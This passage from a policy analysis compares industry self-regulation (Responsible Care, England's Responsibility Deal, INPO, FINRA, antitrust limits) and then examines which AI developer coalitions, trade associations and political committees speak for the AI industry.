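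The problem with all of these comparisons is that firms chose whether to join. Suppose the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce and wanted advice. They would improve slowly even if the advice helped, and the programme would look less effective than it was. If the firms that joined had already planned to cut pollution, the programme would get credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

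King and Lenox tried to correct for this with a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as old, dirty equipment. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But the model can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. The results therefore give no good evidence that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

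Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a better way to separate the effect of membership from a plant's own circumstances. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. For example, Dow Chemical might face strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then take Dow less extra work, because it has to do some of the cleanup anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, though the pressure in New Jersey gives that plant no direct reason to pollute less. Researchers can therefore use the pressure as what economists call an instrument, because it affects whether the Louisiana plant is a member without otherwise affecting how much it pollutes.

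After the adjustment, members did no better on average, and in a few versions of the analysis their air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would have been outside the programme. The programme had looked successful in an early draft's unadjusted figures, which showed toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee falling from 1990 to 2000 by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and 2.6 per cent a year at others.

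The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The instrument works only if plants in the same company don't teach each other how to pollute less. If Dow's engineers took what they had learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would affect pollution in Louisiana directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this, but such tests can't rule it out completely. The change between the draft and final estimates is another reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure of 15.9 per cent. It is much safer to conclude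 that the programme did not reduce members' pollution before outside audits began.

One explanation for why joining a pollution programme would make a plant dirtier is that regulators put less pressure on members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, but members got significantly less attention from regulators. An official who rewards a company for signing a pledge before checking whether it complies may therefore give it less reason to comply.

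### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their final results cover 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Using regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument for membership, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

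They also tried matching, which compares members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join. The estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, so it would miss, for example, a chief executive's unusually strong concern for safety. The instrument can account for such hidden differences, but only if pressure over pollution affects accidents solely through membership. If a company replaces old equipment to cut emissions, that might also make an explosion less likely, and the larger estimate would then overstate the programme's effect. Both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents among members, but one estimate is more than four times the other.

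The formula plausibly explains the difference between safety and pollution. A fatal explosion is hard to hide and costs the company money even if nobody remembers the pledge, but a plant that emits somewhat more than it needs to may attract no attention. The same companies can keep one part of a pledge and neglect another, so a single verdict on whether they "kept their word" is misleading.

### When outsiders began to check

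The association made a serious attempt to fix the programme's most obvious weakness in 2002, when it announced that independent auditors would have to certify its members. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

It also let researchers make a before-and-after comparison using a method called difference-in-differences. Like the event study of association boards, this method subtracts the change in a comparison group, here the plants outside the programme. The result can still be misleading if the two groups would have changed differently without the audits.

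The unit of measurement can also mislead. Suppose members' plants cut their average emissions from 200 tonnes to 160, while other plants go from 100 to 80. The members have cut 20 tonnes more, but both groups have cut 20 per cent. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early analysis by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found a similar pattern. After certification began, the gap between members' and non-members' average emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds. But members had started with much higher emissions, and their percentage rate of decline was no different from that of non-members.

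In the final study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also accounted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms over the same years and found no statistically discernible effect on accidents either. Neither result proves that the audits had no effect, since random variation in the data could hide a small one. The early analysis of emissions had found some signs of improvement in 2009 and 2010.

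The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions were below a particular level. A company with modest goals could therefore pass if it documented its system well. The programme also had less to add over time, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

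Audits have a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A plant that adopts it hires outside auditors to certify its system, but does not have to publish the results, and the penalties for falling short are weak. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, and found that certified plants still reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. In a separate study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants also obeyed the Clean Air Act better than they would have without certification. They took account of each plant's earlier compliance and tried to correct for its choice to seek certification.

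These studies are good evidence that audits can help even when the public never sees the results. They do not show how much more a programme would achieve by publishing the results, but the formula gives a reason to expect some gain, since publication makes customers and campaigners more likely to notice a breach.

Later research on ISO 14001 is less encouraging. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment. Their results suggest that certification can reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that other incentives or regulation may be needed for small firms and for pollution that leaves the site.

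Certification helped under ISO 14001 but apparently did not under Responsible Care, which modelled its audits on the same standard. One possible explanation is that the chemical association imposed audits on every member, while many plants sought ISO 14001 for themselves. A manager who wants a better system may benefit a lot from an audit, while one who only wants to stay in the association may do the minimum. If so, even a careful correction for self-selection may not fully account for how keen the volunteers were. Another possibility is that chemical companies had already made the easy improvements by 2005.

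### Promising what firms already do

A firm can also keep a pledge by promising what it was going to do anyway. In that case c is zero, so the firm keeps its word however unlikely exposure is. England's Public Health Responsibility Deal is a good example because independent researchers tried to work out how much of the promised action was new.

The Department of Health launched the deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and 781 had joined by April 2015. The deal covered the whole country, so there was no obvious group of similar firms outside it to compare with the signatories.

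Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, therefore read what the signatories of six food pledges had said they would do. The department's research programme funded their unit at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, but the department had no role in designing the study or interpreting its results. Two researchers rated each plan separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. A plan to add 10 per cent more vegetables to a company's dishes by a future date would count as a likely result of the deal, but a statement that the company had been cutting calories for years would not.

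| Researchers' judgement | Planned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a result of the deal | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly a result of the deal | 116 | 37% |
| Already done or under way | 114 | 37% |

The deal was therefore responsible for between 26 and 63 per cent of the planned actions, depending on how many of the "possible" ones it prompted. The researchers took the plans at face value, which probably made the deal look more effective than it was. On the other hand, some companies may have had little guidance on how to write a plan and failed to explain what was new. In interviews for the wider evaluation, people involved also said partners had often pledged work that was already planned or under way.

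Some of the most popular pledges led to the least new action. Almost half of the organisations that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers did not credit the deal with motivating any of them. The Food Standards Agency had been working with companies to reduce salt since the early 2000s. The pattern extended beyond food, as Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) found in *Getting England to be more physically active*. They judged that the deal had motivated only 13 per cent of the actions planned under its pledge on active travel, such as walking and cycling to work.

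The food pledges also left out several of the measures that the researchers considered most effective, such as marketing restrictions and an explicit commitment to reduce sugar. These would probably have cost companies more than printing calorie counts on a menu. A coalition that writes its own pledge can achieve a high compliance rate by choosing promises that cost its members little.

It was even harder to find out what happened after companies signed. Many progress reports were missing or vague, and where companies had supplied reports for both 2013 and 2014, the department had replaced the earlier ones on its website. Knai and colleagues could compare progress over time for only nine signatories of the pledge on calorie labelling in restaurants and other outlets. All nine reported some progress, but they were assessing themselves, and companies with good results may be more likely to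 send in usable reports.

A company may score well for keeping a pledge, including an AI safety pledge, while carrying on as before. An official can avoid much of this problem by asking each company, before it signs, what it already does and what it will do differently by a particular date, and recording the answers.

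## What gives an industry body power over its own members

Expulsion is a serious threat only to a firm that needs to be a member. A chemical company can keep selling chemicals after its trade association expels it, but a brokerage expelled by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) generally has to stop dealing with the public. An industry body gains power by making breaches more likely to be caught or by increasing the loss that follows. The American nuclear industry's inspection institute does this mostly in private, while FINRA does much of it in public.

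### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident alarmed the owners of every other nuclear plant, because the public might demand that utilities produce electricity in other ways. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a speech in which one chief executive said, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, tightened its oversight at about the same time.

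No law requires a utility to join INPO, but every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. It has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies. INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

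The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards that often go beyond federal rules, and its teams visit each plant about every two years. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 people, who watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and assess whether managers put safety first. Some reviewers are borrowed from other utilities, and they are hard to fool because they run similar plants. INPO scores plants from 1 (best) to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

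The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also shares each plant's grade with the chief executives of other companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described the practice in 2011. At INPO's annual conference, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them the grade for every site. About 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50 per cent were 2s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment" in an interview for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's standard history of INPO.

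A bad grade also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and charges lower premiums to sites with better grades. The insurer requires operators to be active members of INPO or to show how they will get equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no operator had tried the second option. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a utility that left INPO could put its whole nuclear business at risk.

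The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it gives the utility a chance to report the breach to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the utility doesn't report it. If a member refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership.

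Embarrassment alone did not make Philadelphia Electric fix its Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there. INPO sent letters, arranged more inspections and met executives, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company then proposed a plan for reopening. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The change in leadership took more than three years and a federal order, though people in the industry remember Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. The panel's criticism probably had more effect because the company now needed the NRC's permission to restart.

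### Whether the plants became safer

American nuclear plants have run much more reliably since INPO's founding. In the early 1970s they generated less than half of the electricity they could have at full power all year, and by 2010 about 91 per cent. But a plant can run for more of the year without being safer.

Sudden shutdowns are a better measure of safety, because they strain equipment and can turn one fault into several. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants. They estimated the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage, allowing for factors such as the time since it last refuelled. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. Most of the improvement came at plants that started with high risks.

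We would expect that pattern if INPO put pressure on the weakest plants, but the NRC was doing the same. After the accident it required better control rooms and more training, inspected plants more often, and kept several closed for years. All the utilities had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so David and colleagues could not compare members with non-members, as researchers did with Responsible Care. Their study shows that a large improvement followed the combined response, but it cannot separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's.

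INPO probably made plants safer, since it found real problems and persuaded some owners to fix them, but nobody has isolated how much difference it made. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit for the industry's record, but also point to two later changes, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators and pricing rules that rewarded plants for staying open. About half of the country's reactors also passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these sales, but *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in this line of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

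### Why outsiders cannot check the grades

INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and noticed that inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried that blunt reports might hurt them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said this made discussions more open and candid.

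The public can't get the reports from the government either. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it voluntarily, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). Campaigners such as Nuclear Watch New Mexico object that INPO doesn't create a public record, as the NRC must. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO inspects every plant rigorously enough and whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

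INPO's early reports are good evidence that secrecy makes inspectors more honest. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from telling an honest inspector from a lenient one. They can count a plant's emergency shutdowns and read the NRC's published inspection findings, but they cannot find out whether INPO gave a 2 to a plant that deserved a 4. The secrecy is therefore much easier to defend while the NRC inspects plants separately and publishes the results.

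The NRC now plans to do fewer inspections. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the reduction partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He also described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC relies more on INPO and inspects less, the public will have less evidence to judge whether that reliance is justified.

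Some new reactor companies may also stay outside INPO. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Many of these companies are years from producing electricity, and some may join later. But a start-up with no working reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility that runs ten, and it doesn't yet need the insurer.

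### How FINRA controls brokers

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 people. It writes its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes and can alter or abolish existing rules.

FINRA's staff examine firms and bring disciplinary cases, most of which end in settlements. If a firm contests the charges, a panel decides the case. The panel usually consists of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individuals from working for any member, which usually ends their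 careers as brokers.

The industry does not have a majority on FINRA's board, which normally has 11 governors from outside the industry, 10 from within it and the chief executive. Members elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large ones. About nine-tenths of members are small firms, so large firms have far more seats per firm. INPO's founders also considered a board of outsiders, but gave up the idea because they feared utilities would not accept the board's authority. FINRA has less need to win its members' consent because they cannot leave without giving up most of their business.

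FINRA imposed about $60 million in fines in 2024, down from nearly $90 million in 2023. In a typical year it also bars or suspends several hundred people and expels a few firms. It fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million in 2021, its largest fine. In March 2025 it fined two Robinhood companies $26 million for failures that included weak checks against money laundering. That was less than 1 per cent of Robinhood's 2024 revenue, so bad publicity and the threat of worse penalties may matter more to a large firm than the fine.

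Some firms complain that they have to pay for FINRA, a private regulator they never chose, while investors' advocates worry that it is too lenient towards the industry that funds it. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could encourage it to impose more of them, although it restricts how it spends that money and gets most of its income from fees.

Outsiders can investigate the complaint about leniency because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to study financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. These figures are embarrassing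 for FINRA, but nobody outside the nuclear industry could do a similar study with INPO's grades.

### The Alpine lawsuit

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, has challenged FINRA's right to punish anyone. FINRA accuses Alpine of stealing more than $54 million from clients by charging excessive fees and taking their securities, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*. FINRA also says Alpine disobeyed an order to stop. FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast procedure.

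Alpine's constitutional argument creates a problem for FINRA whether it is private or public. If FINRA is a private body, the private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power it can use without an agency's supervision, but if it is part of the government, the Constitution's Appointments Clause may control how its senior officials are appointed.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a narrow part of the argument. It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. All three judges agreed on this but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The dissenting judge objected that the SEC does not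 control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, as Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports.

FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such an expulsion before it takes effect, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but on 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear its case. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) points out that this left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out later challenges. The Trump administration had opposed Alpine's request, but it argued only that the case was at too early a stage and did not defend FINRA's structure, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

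In April 2026 a federal trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and another brokerage because the firms had not pleaded them adequately. She held that their remaining claim, a right to a jury trial before FINRA penalises them, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). One of Alpine's lawyers said the company would appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

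FINRA has kept nearly all of its powers so far, but the 2024 ruling suggests that its heaviest penalty is lawful only because the SEC can block it. Congress probably could not give a private body the same power to put firms out of business without an agency overseeing it.

### What competition law allows

An industry body that can punish a firm for endangering the public could also punish it for cutting prices. American antitrust law therefore limits what competitors can do together, mainly through the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

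Competitors are free to lobby together. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking companies and made some of its material appear to come from independent groups. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a campaign to influence legislation, even a deceptive one intended to hurt competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this to lobbying executive officials. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant to wear down a rival with legal costs. It protects only the request to the government, so steelmakers can jointly ask Congress to ban a rival material, but they can't safely agree to boycott builders who use it.

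Private standards are riskier because a few firms can sometimes control them. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the leading manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply implying that a rival's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the rival's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

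*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Many states turned the code into law, so the steel companies argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members could have a financial interest in the result.

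Excluding a competitor is not always illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one of them without a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court held that courts should treat such an expulsion as automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete. Otherwise, courts should weigh the expulsion's harm to competition against its benefits.

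Expulsion is an effective penalty when firms cannot manage without the group, but that is also when a court is most likely to treat it as an illegal boycott. Good intentions may not protect the group. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. A rule that requires a safety test is much easier to defend than one that limits prices or output, but competitors who agree to delay a product for safety reasons still take a legal risk. The proposed antitrust exemption for AI developers is meant to address this kind of risk.

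Government supervision can reduce the danger. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were outside antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising them. A body without that protection can take several precautions:

- It can write its safety criteria down in advance and apply them to every firm, without naming a favoured product or supplier.
- It can keep people from ruling on a competitor's product, and stop one side from recruiting voters just before a decision.
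- It can give a firm notice, reasons and an appeal before excluding it. *Northwest* did not make this compulsory, but it helps to show that the exclusion had a legitimate purpose.
- It can have independent staff collect confidential information, and keep companies from exchanging prices, costs or launch plans. INPO, for example, does not share data about power markets, and it expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage.
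- It can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 2004 law also lets standards bodies that register their work avoid triple damages, but it does not protect the companies taking part.

### Why a voluntary body has less power

INPO and FINRA share several sources of power that Responsible Care lacked before its outside audits began in 2005:

| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care before 2005 |
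|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm risks by leaving | Its insurance | Its right to trade for the public | Its place in the trade association |
| Who checks its conduct | INPO's staff and people from other plants | FINRA's staff | The company itself |
| Who learns the result | The owner, other chief executives and the insurer | The public, in disciplinary cases | The association |
| Who can impose more serious penalties | NRC | SEC | Nobody, for breaking the codes |

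An industry body's power depends most on how much a firm would lose by leaving, because a firm that can leave easily can also escape inspections and fines. The SEC learned this from a voluntary programme it began in 2004, in which large investment banks assessed much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices.

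An industry body usually has power over its members only if something outside the group makes it hard to leave. A statute does this for brokers, and an insurer is the main thing that does it for nuclear operators. The oil spill commission suggested that the government could make access to offshore oil depend on joining a safety institute. A major customer could do the same by buying only from members. Without such outside pressure, a new body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would depend on its members' willingness to accept punishment.

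A self-regulator also needs some independence from the industry's lobbyists. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because doing so could make its inspections less credible. The oil spill commission warned against letting the American Petroleum Institute police offshore drilling, because the institute had a long record of opposing stricter safety rules and made decisions by consensus. The oil industry still set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

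Governments sometimes regulate an industry less because it has promised to act voluntarily. American electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency then held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

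## Whom the AI developers' coalitions speak for

The companies that train the most capable AI models have a coalition, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not lobby. General technology associations and political committees do most of the collective campaigning on AI bills, and the companies also lobby individually. So an official who hears "the AI industry's view" of a bill is probably hearing from a group that includes many members that don't train frontier models and lacks some of the companies that do.

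### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies share information, mainly about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also says it "does not engage in lobbying", although *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) had described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. Its tax status, 501(c)(6), is the usual one for American trade associations and would let it lobby if its members changed their minds.

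Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing its membership to six, and the Forum announced no further members up to February 2026. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society. The company's safety reviews must be able to delay or stop a release, and it must support the Forum financially for at least three years. These are sensible conditions for a safety body, but they exclude any developer that thinks the risks are exaggerated. Some of the agreement among members therefore results from how the Forum chooses them.

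Each member company has one seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, of whom four had job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs and none had a title in safety research. Member fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies paid equal shares, each paid $500,000 in 2025, an amount any of them could easily replace if another left. A large member's threat to withdraw funding should therefore matter much less here than in a typical trade association. Losing Google or OpenAI would hurt the Forum mainly because it would represent less of frontier AI development.

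In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats from outsiders and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that the four founders and several philanthropists set up. The fund has awarded $4 million to 12 recipients and more than $5.2 million to another 11. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments.

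The Forum usually claims to speak only for its members. For example, it described a March 2025 proposal on reporting biological safety tests as preliminary thinking across its member firms. But two months later it published a paper on when a model's biological abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and called this an "emerging industry consensus". Six companies can't establish a consensus for an industry that also includes DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, so the March wording was more accurate.

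### How much of the industry the Forum covers

For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be most of a year behind the leader and still qualify. Several Chinese developers would probably qualify, since their best models trail the American ones by months.

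Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers, so the Forum's coverage depends on which companies we count:

| What we count | From Forum members | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies training large general-purpose models (the six members, Nvidia and xAI) | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| The same eight plus Alibaba, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Zhipu | 6 | 14 | 43% |

The second row is debatable because some of the six added companies may not meet the Forum's definition. Counting the most capable models instead of companies would probably give the Forum a higher share, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all members.

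The Forum includes most of the companies that make the most capable models, so it is a useful guide for a government that wants to know how those companies test their models for dangerous abilities. It is a much worse guide to how a rule would affect developers in general, because it has no Chinese or European members. Chinese companies seem unlikely to join soon. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that China had called the American companies' campaign for slower development a "Cold War tactic".

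Companies that specialise in open-weight models are also missing. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. They would find it much harder to follow a rule that requires developers to be able to shut down their models, because they have no control over the copies. Meta partly fills this gap. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Glimmer and a version of its Muse Spark model. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its interests differ from those of a small company that depends on open models.

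### Associations that campaign on AI bills

The technology associations most active on AI bills have much broader memberships than the Forum. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) depend on dues from large internet companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta. Both lobby and bring lawsuits over technology laws, and present themselves as voices for online or technology businesses in general. Many of NetChoice's members sell travel or goods online and would use AI models without training any. When NetChoice opposes an AI bill, it may accurately represent its members but give officials very little information about frontier developers' views.

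The Consumer Technology Association has an even wider membership of more than 1,000 companies and claims to represent the American consumer technology industry. Its members include headphone makers as well as Google. Its board and staff decide its positions, as at most trade associations.

The Chamber of Progress calls itself a technology industry coalition, but it is an unusual one. By its own account, the "corporate partners" that fund it, which have included Amazon and Google, have no seats on its board and no vote or veto over its positions. This protects its staff from direct orders, but it also lets a company that funds the Chamber truthfully deny having chosen the Chamber's position on a bill. An official should treat the Chamber's statements as its staff's views and ask the partners separately for theirs.

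### Political committees with rival donors

The political committees have far more money than the Forum. The Campaign Legal Center puts AI donations ahead of the 2026 midterms at over $180 million, 60 times the Forum's revenue for 2025. The committees have donors instead of members, so AI companies don't vote on whom the committees support.

| Committee | Main AI-related donors | Who runs it | What it campaigns for |
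|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Political strategists from both parties | One national set of AI rules in place of many state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 | Two former members of Congress, one from each party | Stronger AI safeguards, including state ones |
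| Meta's committees, such as the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | People Meta has chosen | State candidates who favour AI development |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its first prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Public First Action then paid for advertising that supported him. AI money therefore funded both sides of the same race, so neither committee could claim to speak for the industry.

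Brockman's donations also make OpenAI's position hard to determine. He gave the money personally, and a company's president can disagree with the company. But few voters or legislators would distinguish his views from OpenAI's, and a legislator who feared Leading the Future's advertising would have reason to care what Brockman wanted, whatever OpenAI wrote in its letters.

### Positions on state, federal and European rules

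The four companies below have disagreed in public about several important AI rules. All four belong to the Forum:

| Rule or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Favoured an override | Favoured an override | Favoured an override |
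| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| California's SB 53, before it passed in 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked for other ways to comply | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| Coordinated slowdown, September 2026 | Proposed it | Supported slowing down | Discussed shared standards with the other two | Rejected it |

California's bill SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down, and the state's attorney general could have sued over serious harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. On the same day, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs",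 though it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

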